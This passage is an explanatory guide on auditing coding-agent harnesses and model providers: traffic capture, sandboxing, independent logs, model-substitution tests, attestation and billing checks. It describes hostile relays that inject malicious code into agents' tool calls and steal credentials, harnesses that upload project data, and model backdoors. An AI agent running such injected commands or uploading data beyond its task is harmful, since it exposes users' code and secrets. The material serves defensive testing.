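A basic recording of network traffic shows which servers the harness contacts, without decrypting anything. In *Inspecting Claude Code's Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying*, McCanna explains that Linux capture tools record everything on a network interface, so a browser's traffic gets mixed in with the agent's. McCanna therefore runs Claude Code in a network namespace, which gives it a private connection. Its traffic is encrypted, but the server's name is still visible when a connection opens.

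McCanna found that Claude Code's WebFetch tool connects to websites directly from the user's machine, not through Anthropic's servers, so an agent on an office computer may be able to open internal pages that outsiders can't reach.

To read the contents, the tester needs a decrypting proxy such as mitmproxy, the tool cereblab used. Claude Code works with such proxies, according to Anthropic's *Enterprise network configuration*, because many companies inspect their employees' traffic. C# Corner warns that if Claude Code doesn't trust the proxy's certificate, it may fail without an error message and leave the recording empty. An empty recording therefore isn't evidence that the program sent nothing. Testers should get permission before doing this at work, since security software often treats such proxies as hacking tools.

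A harness could ignore the proxy setting, or upload through a separate process, as Grok Build did. It's safer to route all of the test machine's traffic through the proxy and block all other outbound connections.

The tester then plants marked files, as cereblab did, and searches the recorded traffic for the markers. Compressed data needs unpacking first.

The tester should also add up the bytes sent to each address, counting model requests separately. This works even if the harness encrypts a file before sending it, as ZCode did. The proxy removes the connection's encryption but not the file's, so no marker appears, although the size, time and destination are still visible. With the source code, a user could find out what goes into the encrypted file.

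A program with certificate pinning accepts only certificates chosen by its maker, so it rejects the proxy's. The tester can then see at most server names and data sizes, and the program may refuse to run. If the harness is open source, a user can remove the pinning and recompile it.

Open-source harnesses need traffic tests as well, even though their code is public. A Hacker News commenter set up OpenCode with only a local model, then found in testing that it was sending prompts to a cloud service to generate session titles.

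### 4. Limit what the harness can reach (no source code needed)

After the test, the user can block every connection the harness doesn't need. OpenAI's early instructions for Codex CLI recommended doing this on Linux by running it in a container whose firewall allowed only connections to OpenAI's API. Claude Code needs to reach Anthropic's API and a sign-in server, as well as other servers for updates and some features. Anthropic says two of the addresses Claude Code contacts are used only for optional telemetry.

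The operating system, a container or a separate firewall should enforce these limits, because upload code in the harness can bypass the harness's own permission rules.

Blocking by server name would not have stopped most of Grok Build's uploads, because the model requests and the repository uploads went to the same server. A firewall that allowed one also allowed the other. A decrypting proxy could have told them apart by their paths on that server. But filtering by server or path won't help if a harness hides extra files inside its ordinary model requests.

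Limiting which files the harness can read is more reliable, because it can't send the rest. The simplest way is to run it in a container or virtual machine that holds only the project, with no home folder, SSH keys or password database. A harness's "workspace" setting may not limit what the agent can read. In Codex CLI, the setting that Zhu and colleagues tested restricts where the agent can write but lets it read most of the disk.

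The user can also give the agent a copy of the project without its Git history, which removes passwords that someone committed and later deleted. But the agent then can't look up why someone made an old change. With the network blocked, the user has to install packages beforehand or provide a local mirror.

### 5. Keep a record the agent can't change (no source code needed)

Claude Code stores its session logs on the user's machine for up to 30 days by default. An agent that runs with the user's permissions can usually edit or delete such files. Some harnesses also let users turn recording off.

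A second copy of the logs should go to another computer, or at least to an account that the agent can't use. The proxy can record each request and each tool call in the model's replies, and the operating system can record which programs actually started. Approvals are harder to verify because usually only the harness records whether the user clicked "yes". The best option is to copy the harness's log to the other computer as the session runs.

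Monperrus's *Reproducible agent trajectory* describes a script of about 120 lines that tests a log by running the recorded shell commands again and checking whether their output matches exactly. The output can differ even if nobody altered the log, since a test suite may print how long it took. The script should run in a disposable container, because it will also repeat any harmful command.

These records need protection of their own. They contain everything the model received, including any passwords the agent read.

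### A small example

Suppose a company is considering version 3.2 of a closed harness. The harness and all the figures here are invented. The tester installs it on a virtual machine with no real data, turns off updates and sends all traffic through mitmproxy. The test project contains:

- `billing.py`, with the marker `ALPHA-7731`
- `notes.txt`, which no task requires, with the marker `BRAVO-7731`
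- a deleted file that survives only in the Git history, with the marker `CHARLIE-7731`
- 20 MB of random data, which can't be compressed much

The tester first asks the agent to explain `billing.py`. `ALPHA-7731` should appear in the model requests, and if it doesn't, something is wrong with the recording or the search. The tester then restores the machine to its original state and enters a second prompt: "Reply OK. Do not read any files."

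| Destination | "Explain billing.py" | "Reply OK" | Markers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.20 MB | 0.10 MB | ALPHA, first run only |
| Usage metrics | 0.02 MB | 0.01 MB | None |
| Storage server | 20.3 MB | 20.3 MB | None; the data is encrypted |

The model requests look normal, but the storage traffic doesn't. The tester can't read that traffic, so it could contain the markers even though none were found. To find out whether the upload depends on the project, the tester increases the random data to 40 MB and repeats the second prompt, and the upload grows to 40.3 MB.

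Version 3.2 fails the test. It almost certainly uploads the project's contents, even when the task requires no files. The result doesn't show whether `notes.txt` or the Git history was included, or what the vendor does with the data. The company could look for a setting that stops the upload and run the test again, or choose another harness.

If there had been no storage traffic, the company could have concluded only that this version sent none of the unneeded files in these runs, with this account and these settings. Before the company approves it, the tester should try longer sessions and repeat the test on several days, in case uploads are only occasional.

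### Using only public code

Linacre (2026), in *Using AI agents effectively without trusting them*, suggests a way to avoid much of this work. Linacre writes about government, where many teams already publish their code. If a clean, isolated sandbox contains only public code, an agent can work there for hours without access to anything secret. Linacre has found this useful for fixing bugs, improving performance, building experimental features and understanding complex systems.

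A team with private code could try to remove the sensitive parts first, but it might have to review every line to find them. Open-source teams check for and remove sensitive parts throughout development, so when a new model or harness comes out, they can try it on public code straight away.

I think this is the best option for teams that already work in the open. A prompt can still reveal an unannounced security flaw, so it needs care. The sandbox must not contain passwords for other systems, and someone has to review the agent's code before using it. Linacre accepts that some tasks require sensitive information, and those still need the other checks.

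### What each check can find

| Step | What it detects | What it misses | Works on a closed harness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check signatures and provenance | Files from an unauthorised publisher or build | Harmful code in an official release | Signatures, yes; provenance is of little use without the source |
| Rebuild from source | Differences between the source and the program | Harmful code in the source; a compromised compiler | No |
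| Fix the version and compare server settings | Updates and changed flags | Flags that don't appear in the traffic; changes on the server | Yes, but flags are harder to interpret |
| Record traffic with marked files | Unexpected uploads, their size and destination | Encrypted contents; behaviour that didn't occur during the test | Yes, but pinning hides the contents |
| Limit network and file access | Attempts to reach blocked servers or files | Data hidden in permitted requests | Yes |
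| Keep a separate record | Later changes to the log; unexpected commands | False approval records from the harness | Yes, except for approvals |
| Use only public code | Nothing, but it limits what can leak | Sensitive prompts; insecure code from the agent | Yes |

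## Checking what a hosted model provider runs, charges and keeps

An open-source harness lets users see exactly what it sends, but they can't read the software that handles the request on the provider's servers. They get back text, a model name and a token count, and they have to trust the provider that the name and count are correct.

Many users also have a second company to check, the relay that forwards their requests to model providers. Some researchers call it a router or gateway. People use relays to reach many models through one account, to save money, or because a provider doesn't sell in their country. A relay decrypts each request before forwarding it, so it can read and alter everything in the requests and responses.

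### Comparing answers with a reference copy

Companies that host open-weight models can save money by quantizing them, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory for the weights by three-quarters. The quantized model often works nearly as well, but it isn't quite the model the customer ordered. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the French government's site for comparing models, warns that some hosts may serve quantized copies without explicitly disclosing it. A host could also fine-tune the model, add its own instructions or substitute a smaller model.

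Asking a hosted model what it is doesn't help much in checking which model the provider runs. Cai, Shi and colleagues (*Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, 2025) used a system prompt to tell three other companies' models that they were Meta's Llama, and when asked, the models mostly answered that they were. Even without that prompt, the models could name their family and developer but not reliably their size or precision.

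A single answer also reveals little, because a model chooses its words partly at random. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare many answers:

1. Send the same 25 or so prompts to the suspect service and to a trusted copy of the model, and collect about ten answers per prompt from each.
2. Measure how alike two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions where they have the same token.
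3. Average this similarity within the trusted set ($S_{TT}$), within the suspect set ($S_{SS}$) and between the two ($S_{TS}$), then calculate the distance $D = S_{TT} + S_{SS} - 2S_{TS}$.
4. Shuffle the labels "trusted" and "suspect" many times and recalculate $D$ each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value as large as the real one, flag the service.

If both services run the same model, two answers from different services are about as alike as two from the same service, so $D$ is close to zero. The test had a median detection rate of 77.4% on models the researchers had altered themselves, for example by quantizing them.

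They then tested 31 endpoints (addresses where a company serves a particular model) that offered Llama models in summer 2024. Each test cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, and some differed more than a completely different model would have. These differences don't prove anyone cheated, since a host can also get the settings wrong.

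### A worked example

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use simpler questions, which ask the model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Even when told to choose at random, models pick some options much more often than others, and the favoured options differ from model to model. For each of five such questions, the researchers collect 1,000 reusable answers from a trusted endpoint and 50 answers from the relay.

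Suppose one question asks for a colour and produces these answers (the numbers are invented):

| | Red | Green | Blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official service | 600 | 300 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Relay | 18 | 20 | 12 | 50 |
| Expected from the relay if the models are the same | 29.4 | 15.2 | 5.3 | 50 |

The expected numbers come from pooling both sets. Of all 1,050 answers, 618 are "red", or 58.9%, and 58.9% of 50 is 29.4. The chi-squared statistic adds up the gaps between observed and expected numbers for both services:

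$$\chi^2=\sum\frac{(\text{observed}-\text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}}\approx 15.0$$

With three possible answers, the probability of getting a value at least this large by chance, called the p-value, is $e^{-15.0/2}$, or about 0.0006. A small p-value means that the two services probably differ.

Suppose the other four questions give p-values of 0.40, 0.70, 0.15 and 0.55. A plain average of all five would be 0.36 and would hide the one strong result. Miao and colleagues instead use a formula in which very small p-values count for much more:

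$$p=\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\left(\frac15\sum_{j=1}^{5}\tan\left[\pi\left(\tfrac12-p_j\right)\right]\right)\approx 0.003$$

The combined p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the auditor concludes that the relay isn't providing the same service as the official endpoint. It is about five times the smallest individual p-value, which is reasonable because the auditor had five chances to find a difference.

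Miao and colleagues tested the method on 16 models, secretly replacing each one with each of the others. They studied four of the advertised models more closely, and tests of 250 requests gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time for each. Testing one of the four cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, plus at most 96 cents for the reusable reference answers.

But a relay can fail this test while running the right model, because adding a system prompt or changing a setting shifts some models' preferences enough to cause a failure. Failing is a good reason to question the relay's operator or stop using the relay, but it doesn't prove that the operator swapped the model.

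### What these tests miss

A dishonest host can use the cheaper model for only some requests. When Cai and colleagues took a fifth of the answers from a quantized copy and the rest from the original, Gao's test flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag an honest service.

A closely related substitute is also hard to catch when a relay uses it for only some answers. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested relays with 25 questions per model that the advertised model could answer but cheaper ones often could not. The study first simulated relays that replaced GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of GPT-6 Luna, a much cheaper OpenAI model. The test flagged 4.0% of the simulated relays when a quarter of the answers were replaced, and every relay when all the answers were replaced. When the substitute was Claude Haiku 4.5, replacing a quarter of Astra's answers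 was enough for the test to flag the relay every time.

A host that recognises the test questions can send them to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. Gao's method offers some protection because it works with any prompts, so a company can test the host with examples from its own work.

The evidence on whether quantization can be detected is mixed. Cai and colleagues trained programs to tell the text of quantized models from that of the originals, but the programs did no better than chance. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, an 8-bit Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 77.8%, close to the original's 78.2%. However, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that quantization becomes easier to detect as models get larger, which helps with coding agents because they mostly use large models.

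### Why closed models are harder to test

Anyone with enough hardware can run a trusted copy of an open-weight model and compare a provider's answers with it. For Claude or GPT-6, the only reference is the maker's own service. A user can compare a relay's answers with Anthropic's, but has no independent copy of Claude for checking Anthropic itself. If a company quantized its model before launch, every reference answer would come from the quantized version.

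Users can save a model's answers and compare them with its answers a month later. This may show that something changed, but not whether the provider replaced the model, altered its instructions or introduced a fault.

Log probabilities, the scores a model gives to the tokens it might choose, would help a tester check which model a provider runs. Cai and colleagues found them much more revealing than text. But the tester needs the model's weights to calculate the correct scores, and the provider has to disclose its own scores. In March 2025, OpenAI returned the top 20 scores for each token and Anthropic returned none.

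Relays that resell closed models are easier to test, and researchers have found many problems with them. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers that don't disclose where they get their access. They tested 24 endpoints from three of these resellers, and 11 failed an identity test. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers.

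Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten relays. They trained a program to recognise each model by its answers, and it recognised GPT-5 in 97% of the answers from OpenAI's own service but only 13% of those from one relay. They also tested whether GPT-4o remembered an early detail in 25-turn conversations. Near the end, the official service passed all five times and one relay passed once. That relay may have used a weaker model or silently truncated the conversation. In a coding session, either could make the agent forget the user's instructions.

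In the most recent study, Wu and colleagues tested 20 relays. In the first round, answers differed from the official ones at seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the ten that charged the official price or more, though a gap that size could be chance ($p = 0.07$). Relays need repeated testing, even those that charge full price. One full-price relay passed in the first round but failed about two weeks later, when it sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded. It got the same questions right on other attempts, so it may have been sending part of its traffic to an older model.

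### Remote attestation

A provider could prove what it runs instead of leaving customers to guess from the answers. Some processors, including Nvidia's recent data-centre chips, can run software in a protected area that the server's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. Remote attestation lets a distant user check what is in that area:

1. The provider publishes the source code of its inference software and a hash of the model's weights. From these, anyone can calculate the "measurement", a hash of everything the protected area should contain.
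2. When the server starts, the processor measures the software it actually loads.
3. The user's program sends a random number. The processor returns a statement with the measurement, that number and a public encryption key, signed with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. The user's program checks the signature and compares the measurement with the published one. The random number shows that the statement is new.
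5. If everything matches, the program encrypts the request with the public key. Only the software in the protected area can decrypt it.

The check has to come before users send the request, because if it fails afterwards, the wrong software already has the code. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that existing attested relays for language models let users check them only after sending the contents of their request.

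Protection slows inference modestly. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without it. With 64 requests at a time, protection reduced total output by 2.9%, though users waited 16% longer for the first token. With a single request, output fell by 15%.

Attestation depends on the provider offering it and on a reproducible build of the inference software. Without such a build, users can't tell which software the measurement corresponds to. Some companies do offer attestation, including Tinfoil, a US startup that launched a service for running open-weight models this way in 2025. The maker of a closed model could also attest its software and publish only a hash of the weights, which would let customers detect changes to the weights without revealing them.

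With attestation, users rely on the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider's honesty, but the chips have weaknesses. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to spy on the connection between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted signing keys from Intel machines and used them to fake attestations, including for work on Nvidia chips. The attack requires physical access to the server, so attestation protects users less against the provider than against a remote hacker.

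### Checking the computation itself

Verifiable inference is meant to show that a particular answer came from a particular model. In principle a provider could attach a mathematical proof to every answer, but such proofs are still far too slow for large models. The practical methods rely on someone repeating part of the computation.

TOPLOC, which Prime Intellect published in 2025, is one way to check which model a provider ran. While the model generates text, the provider saves a compressed record of some of the model's internal numbers. An auditor with the same weights later feeds in the finished text and checks whether the internal numbers match the record, allowing for small differences between machines. This is faster than generating the text again because the model can process existing text all at once. The record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, so storing it costs almost nothing.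 The auditor's hardware costs more because it has to be able to run the model.

*DiFR* (2025) describes a method that needs no record of the model's internal numbers. The provider and auditor share the seed, the number that determines the model's random choices, so an auditor running the same model should get nearly the same tokens. This makes the comparison much more precise than Gao's test, which has to allow for all the different answers the advertised model might give.

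Both methods work only for an auditor who has the weights. For closed models, *IMMACULATE* (2026) suggests running the reference calculation at full precision inside protected hardware. Its tests covered quantization and replacing a model with a smaller one. They did not cover such replacements for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, because the larger versions were too expensive to run. DeepSeek's models are of this type, so detection of these replacements is untested for some of the models that coding-agent users care about most.

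An auditor can check a random sample of answers instead of all of them. If a host cheats on 5% of requests and the auditor reliably checks 100 chosen at random, the chance of missing all the cheating is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. But the host has to commit to its records before it knows which requests the auditor will pick. Otherwise it could redo those requests honestly.

### Relays that alter the model's instructions

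A hostile relay can change a tool call after the model writes it, so that the harness runs a command the model never produced. This can do more direct harm than a wrong model, which may write bad code.

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, bought access to 28 relays and collected 400 free ones. Nine of the 428, including one paid relay, inserted malicious code into tool calls. The researchers also planted cloud credentials in the traffic, and those sent through 17 of the free relays were later used.

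*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post based on the full paper, adds that one relay did nothing malicious for the first 50 requests, so a quick trial would have found nothing wrong. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and OpenClaw with altered tool calls. None of the four checked whether a call really came from the model, so an open licence doesn't protect users from this attack.

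Most of these relays came from Chinese-language marketplaces and public communities, so the figures are weak evidence about established companies. Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in 3,332 responses from the 20 relays they tested. However, their requests contained no credentials and they didn't run any tool calls, so a relay that attacks only valuable targets might not have tampered with the responses. Four relays returned tool calls when the request had forbidden them, but the calls named only a harmless placeholder tool and may have resulted from a fault.

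Providers could close this gap by signing their responses. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2026) proposes a system in which the provider signs the parts of a response that determine what the agent will do, such as the tool's name and inputs. A small program on the user's machine checks the signature before the harness acts, and detects if a relay has removed it. The signature doesn't cover the message's exact layout, because honest relays often reformat it. In tests on a popular relay program, the system rejected every altered response and no legitimate ones, and added 0.0167% to the response time.

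Given how little it takes, it's hard to see a good reason for providers not to sign their tool calls. According to the blog post, Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that did. A signature would show that the response came from the provider, but not which model wrote it, and it wouldn't stop a relay from copying passwords out of a request.

Until providers sign their responses, the safest choice is to connect to them directly. Someone who has to use a relay should at least keep the sandbox on and approve commands by hand. Liu and colleagues also set up insecure relays as decoys, and other people's traffic soon passed through them. Of the 440 Codex sessions they saw, 401 approved commands automatically, so a hostile relay could have run almost anything on those machines.

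### Token counts and the bill

Users can check part of a bill themselves by multiplying the reported number of tokens by the listed price and comparing the result with the charge. Most relays pass this check. Lin and colleagues found that eight of ten charged the right amount for GPT-4o, while the other two overcharged by 7.6% and 62.8%. Wu and colleagues could see account balances at six relays, and all six matched to the cent.

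The reported number of tokens may also be wrong. Wu and colleagues sent identical requests to relays and to the official services. For one question, OpenAI counted 36 input tokens, while two relays reported 4,416. In all, five relays reported between about 4,200 and 60,000 extra tokens per request. The relays may have added long instructions, or they may have inflated the count. Users can't tell which, but at one relay they certainly paid for the extra tokens.

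The extra cost per request is small, but an agent makes many requests. At OpenAI's price for cached input, an extra 4,224 tokens per request would add 21 cents to the 50-request session on GPT-6 Astra, which otherwise costs $6.06. An extra 59,500 cached tokens per request would add about 60 cents to the $1.76 session on Claude Opus 5.5.

The relay that charged for extra tokens sold Astra at 15% of OpenAI's price, so its customers still saved money. But they may not have got the official model. In the first round, the relay's version answered 74% of the test questions correctly, compared with 99% for the official one.

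Users can also lose the caching discount when they go through a relay. In Lin and colleagues' billing test, seven of the ten relays billed no tokens at the discounted cached rate. This made little difference in the test because most of the bill was for output, but losing the discount can make a coding agent's bill several times larger.

Hidden reasoning, which providers bill as output, is the hardest part of a bill to check. If an answer has 500 visible tokens and the bill lists 2,500 output tokens, the user has to trust the provider about the other 2,000.

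Researchers have suggested several ways to audit this. In CoIn, a 2025 method, the provider computes hashes of the hidden tokens as it produces them. An auditor can later request a few samples and check that they match the hashes and are relevant to the question. This needs the provider's cooperation. Another method works without it by estimating how much reasoning a question should have needed and comparing that with the bill, but reasoning length varies so much that this can catch only large discrepancies. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) addresses a related problem, whether a service applied the reasoning effort that the customer selected, and proposes a test that doesn't need a trusted copy of the model.

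### Zero data retention

Large US providers normally store requests for about 30 days, according to Hegghammer. A zero data retention agreement forbids this. Anthropic enables zero data retention separately for each organisation and doesn't offer it to all of them. A company should therefore check that the agreement covers the account its developers use.

A promise from Anthropic doesn't bind a relay that reads the text on its way to the company. The contract should also specify what happens to cached requests.

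Nobody can confirm from outside that a provider keeps the promise. As Wu and colleagues note, a relay can store every conversation and still return correct answers. Planted credentials, like those in Liu and colleagues' study, can reveal that someone read the traffic and misused it. But even if nobody uses the credentials, a copy of the traffic may still be stored.

An auditor with access to the provider's systems can read the code that writes logs, look through the storage and check who has access to it. This makes careless storage much less likely. But an auditor can't prove that no copy exists somewhere else, and Z.ai's empty storage bucket couldn't prove that either.

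Attestation can back a provider's promise not to keep requests with a technical safeguard as well as a contract. If the published inference software has no code for saving requests, and only that software can decrypt them, the provider has no readable copy to keep. It could store the encrypted traffic but couldn't read it without the key. This safeguard depends on the hardware staying secure, and an attack like TEE.fail would defeat it.

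The contract is still worth having for most companies, because it gives them someone to sue and gives the provider a reason to design systems that don't store data. But companies with code that must never leak shouldn't rely on it alone.

### Running the model yourself

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't have to ask most of these questions. It knows which weights it loaded, sends no requests through a relay, pays no per-token fees, and decides how long to keep the logs.

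Anyone who runs a downloaded model has to check the download. If the file's hash matches the one the developer published, it's the right file. But many people download quantized copies made by others, and *Broken on Arrival* (2026) found that some of those in public collections don't work at all. The paper also cites research in which a model behaved maliciously only after it was quantized. It's safer to quantize the original weights oneself or use a quantized copy from the developer.

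Hardware is the main expense. GLM-5.2's 744 GB of weights would fit on eight Nvidia H200 cards with 141 GB of memory each. At an assumed rental price of $3 per card per hour, running all eight around the clock would cost about $17,500 a month.

Miao and colleagues list GLM-5.2 at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. At those prices, the 50-request session would cost $4.94 from a host without caching discounts. The company would need about 3,500 sessions a month to break even, or roughly 32 developers running five sessions every working day. With caching discounts it would need many more, and it would also have to pay someone to maintain the system. Few companies will therefore save money this way, and the better reason to do it is control over the data.

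If a company rents the cards, the owner of the data centre still has physical access to them. To rule out access by anyone else, the company has to buy the hardware or rely on attestation.

Even then, the company knows only that it is running the model the developer published. A matching hash does not show what text the developer trained the model on, or whether someone planted a backdoor in that text. A company that needs to know what went into its model has to choose a fully open one, such as OLMo, and probably accept weaker results.
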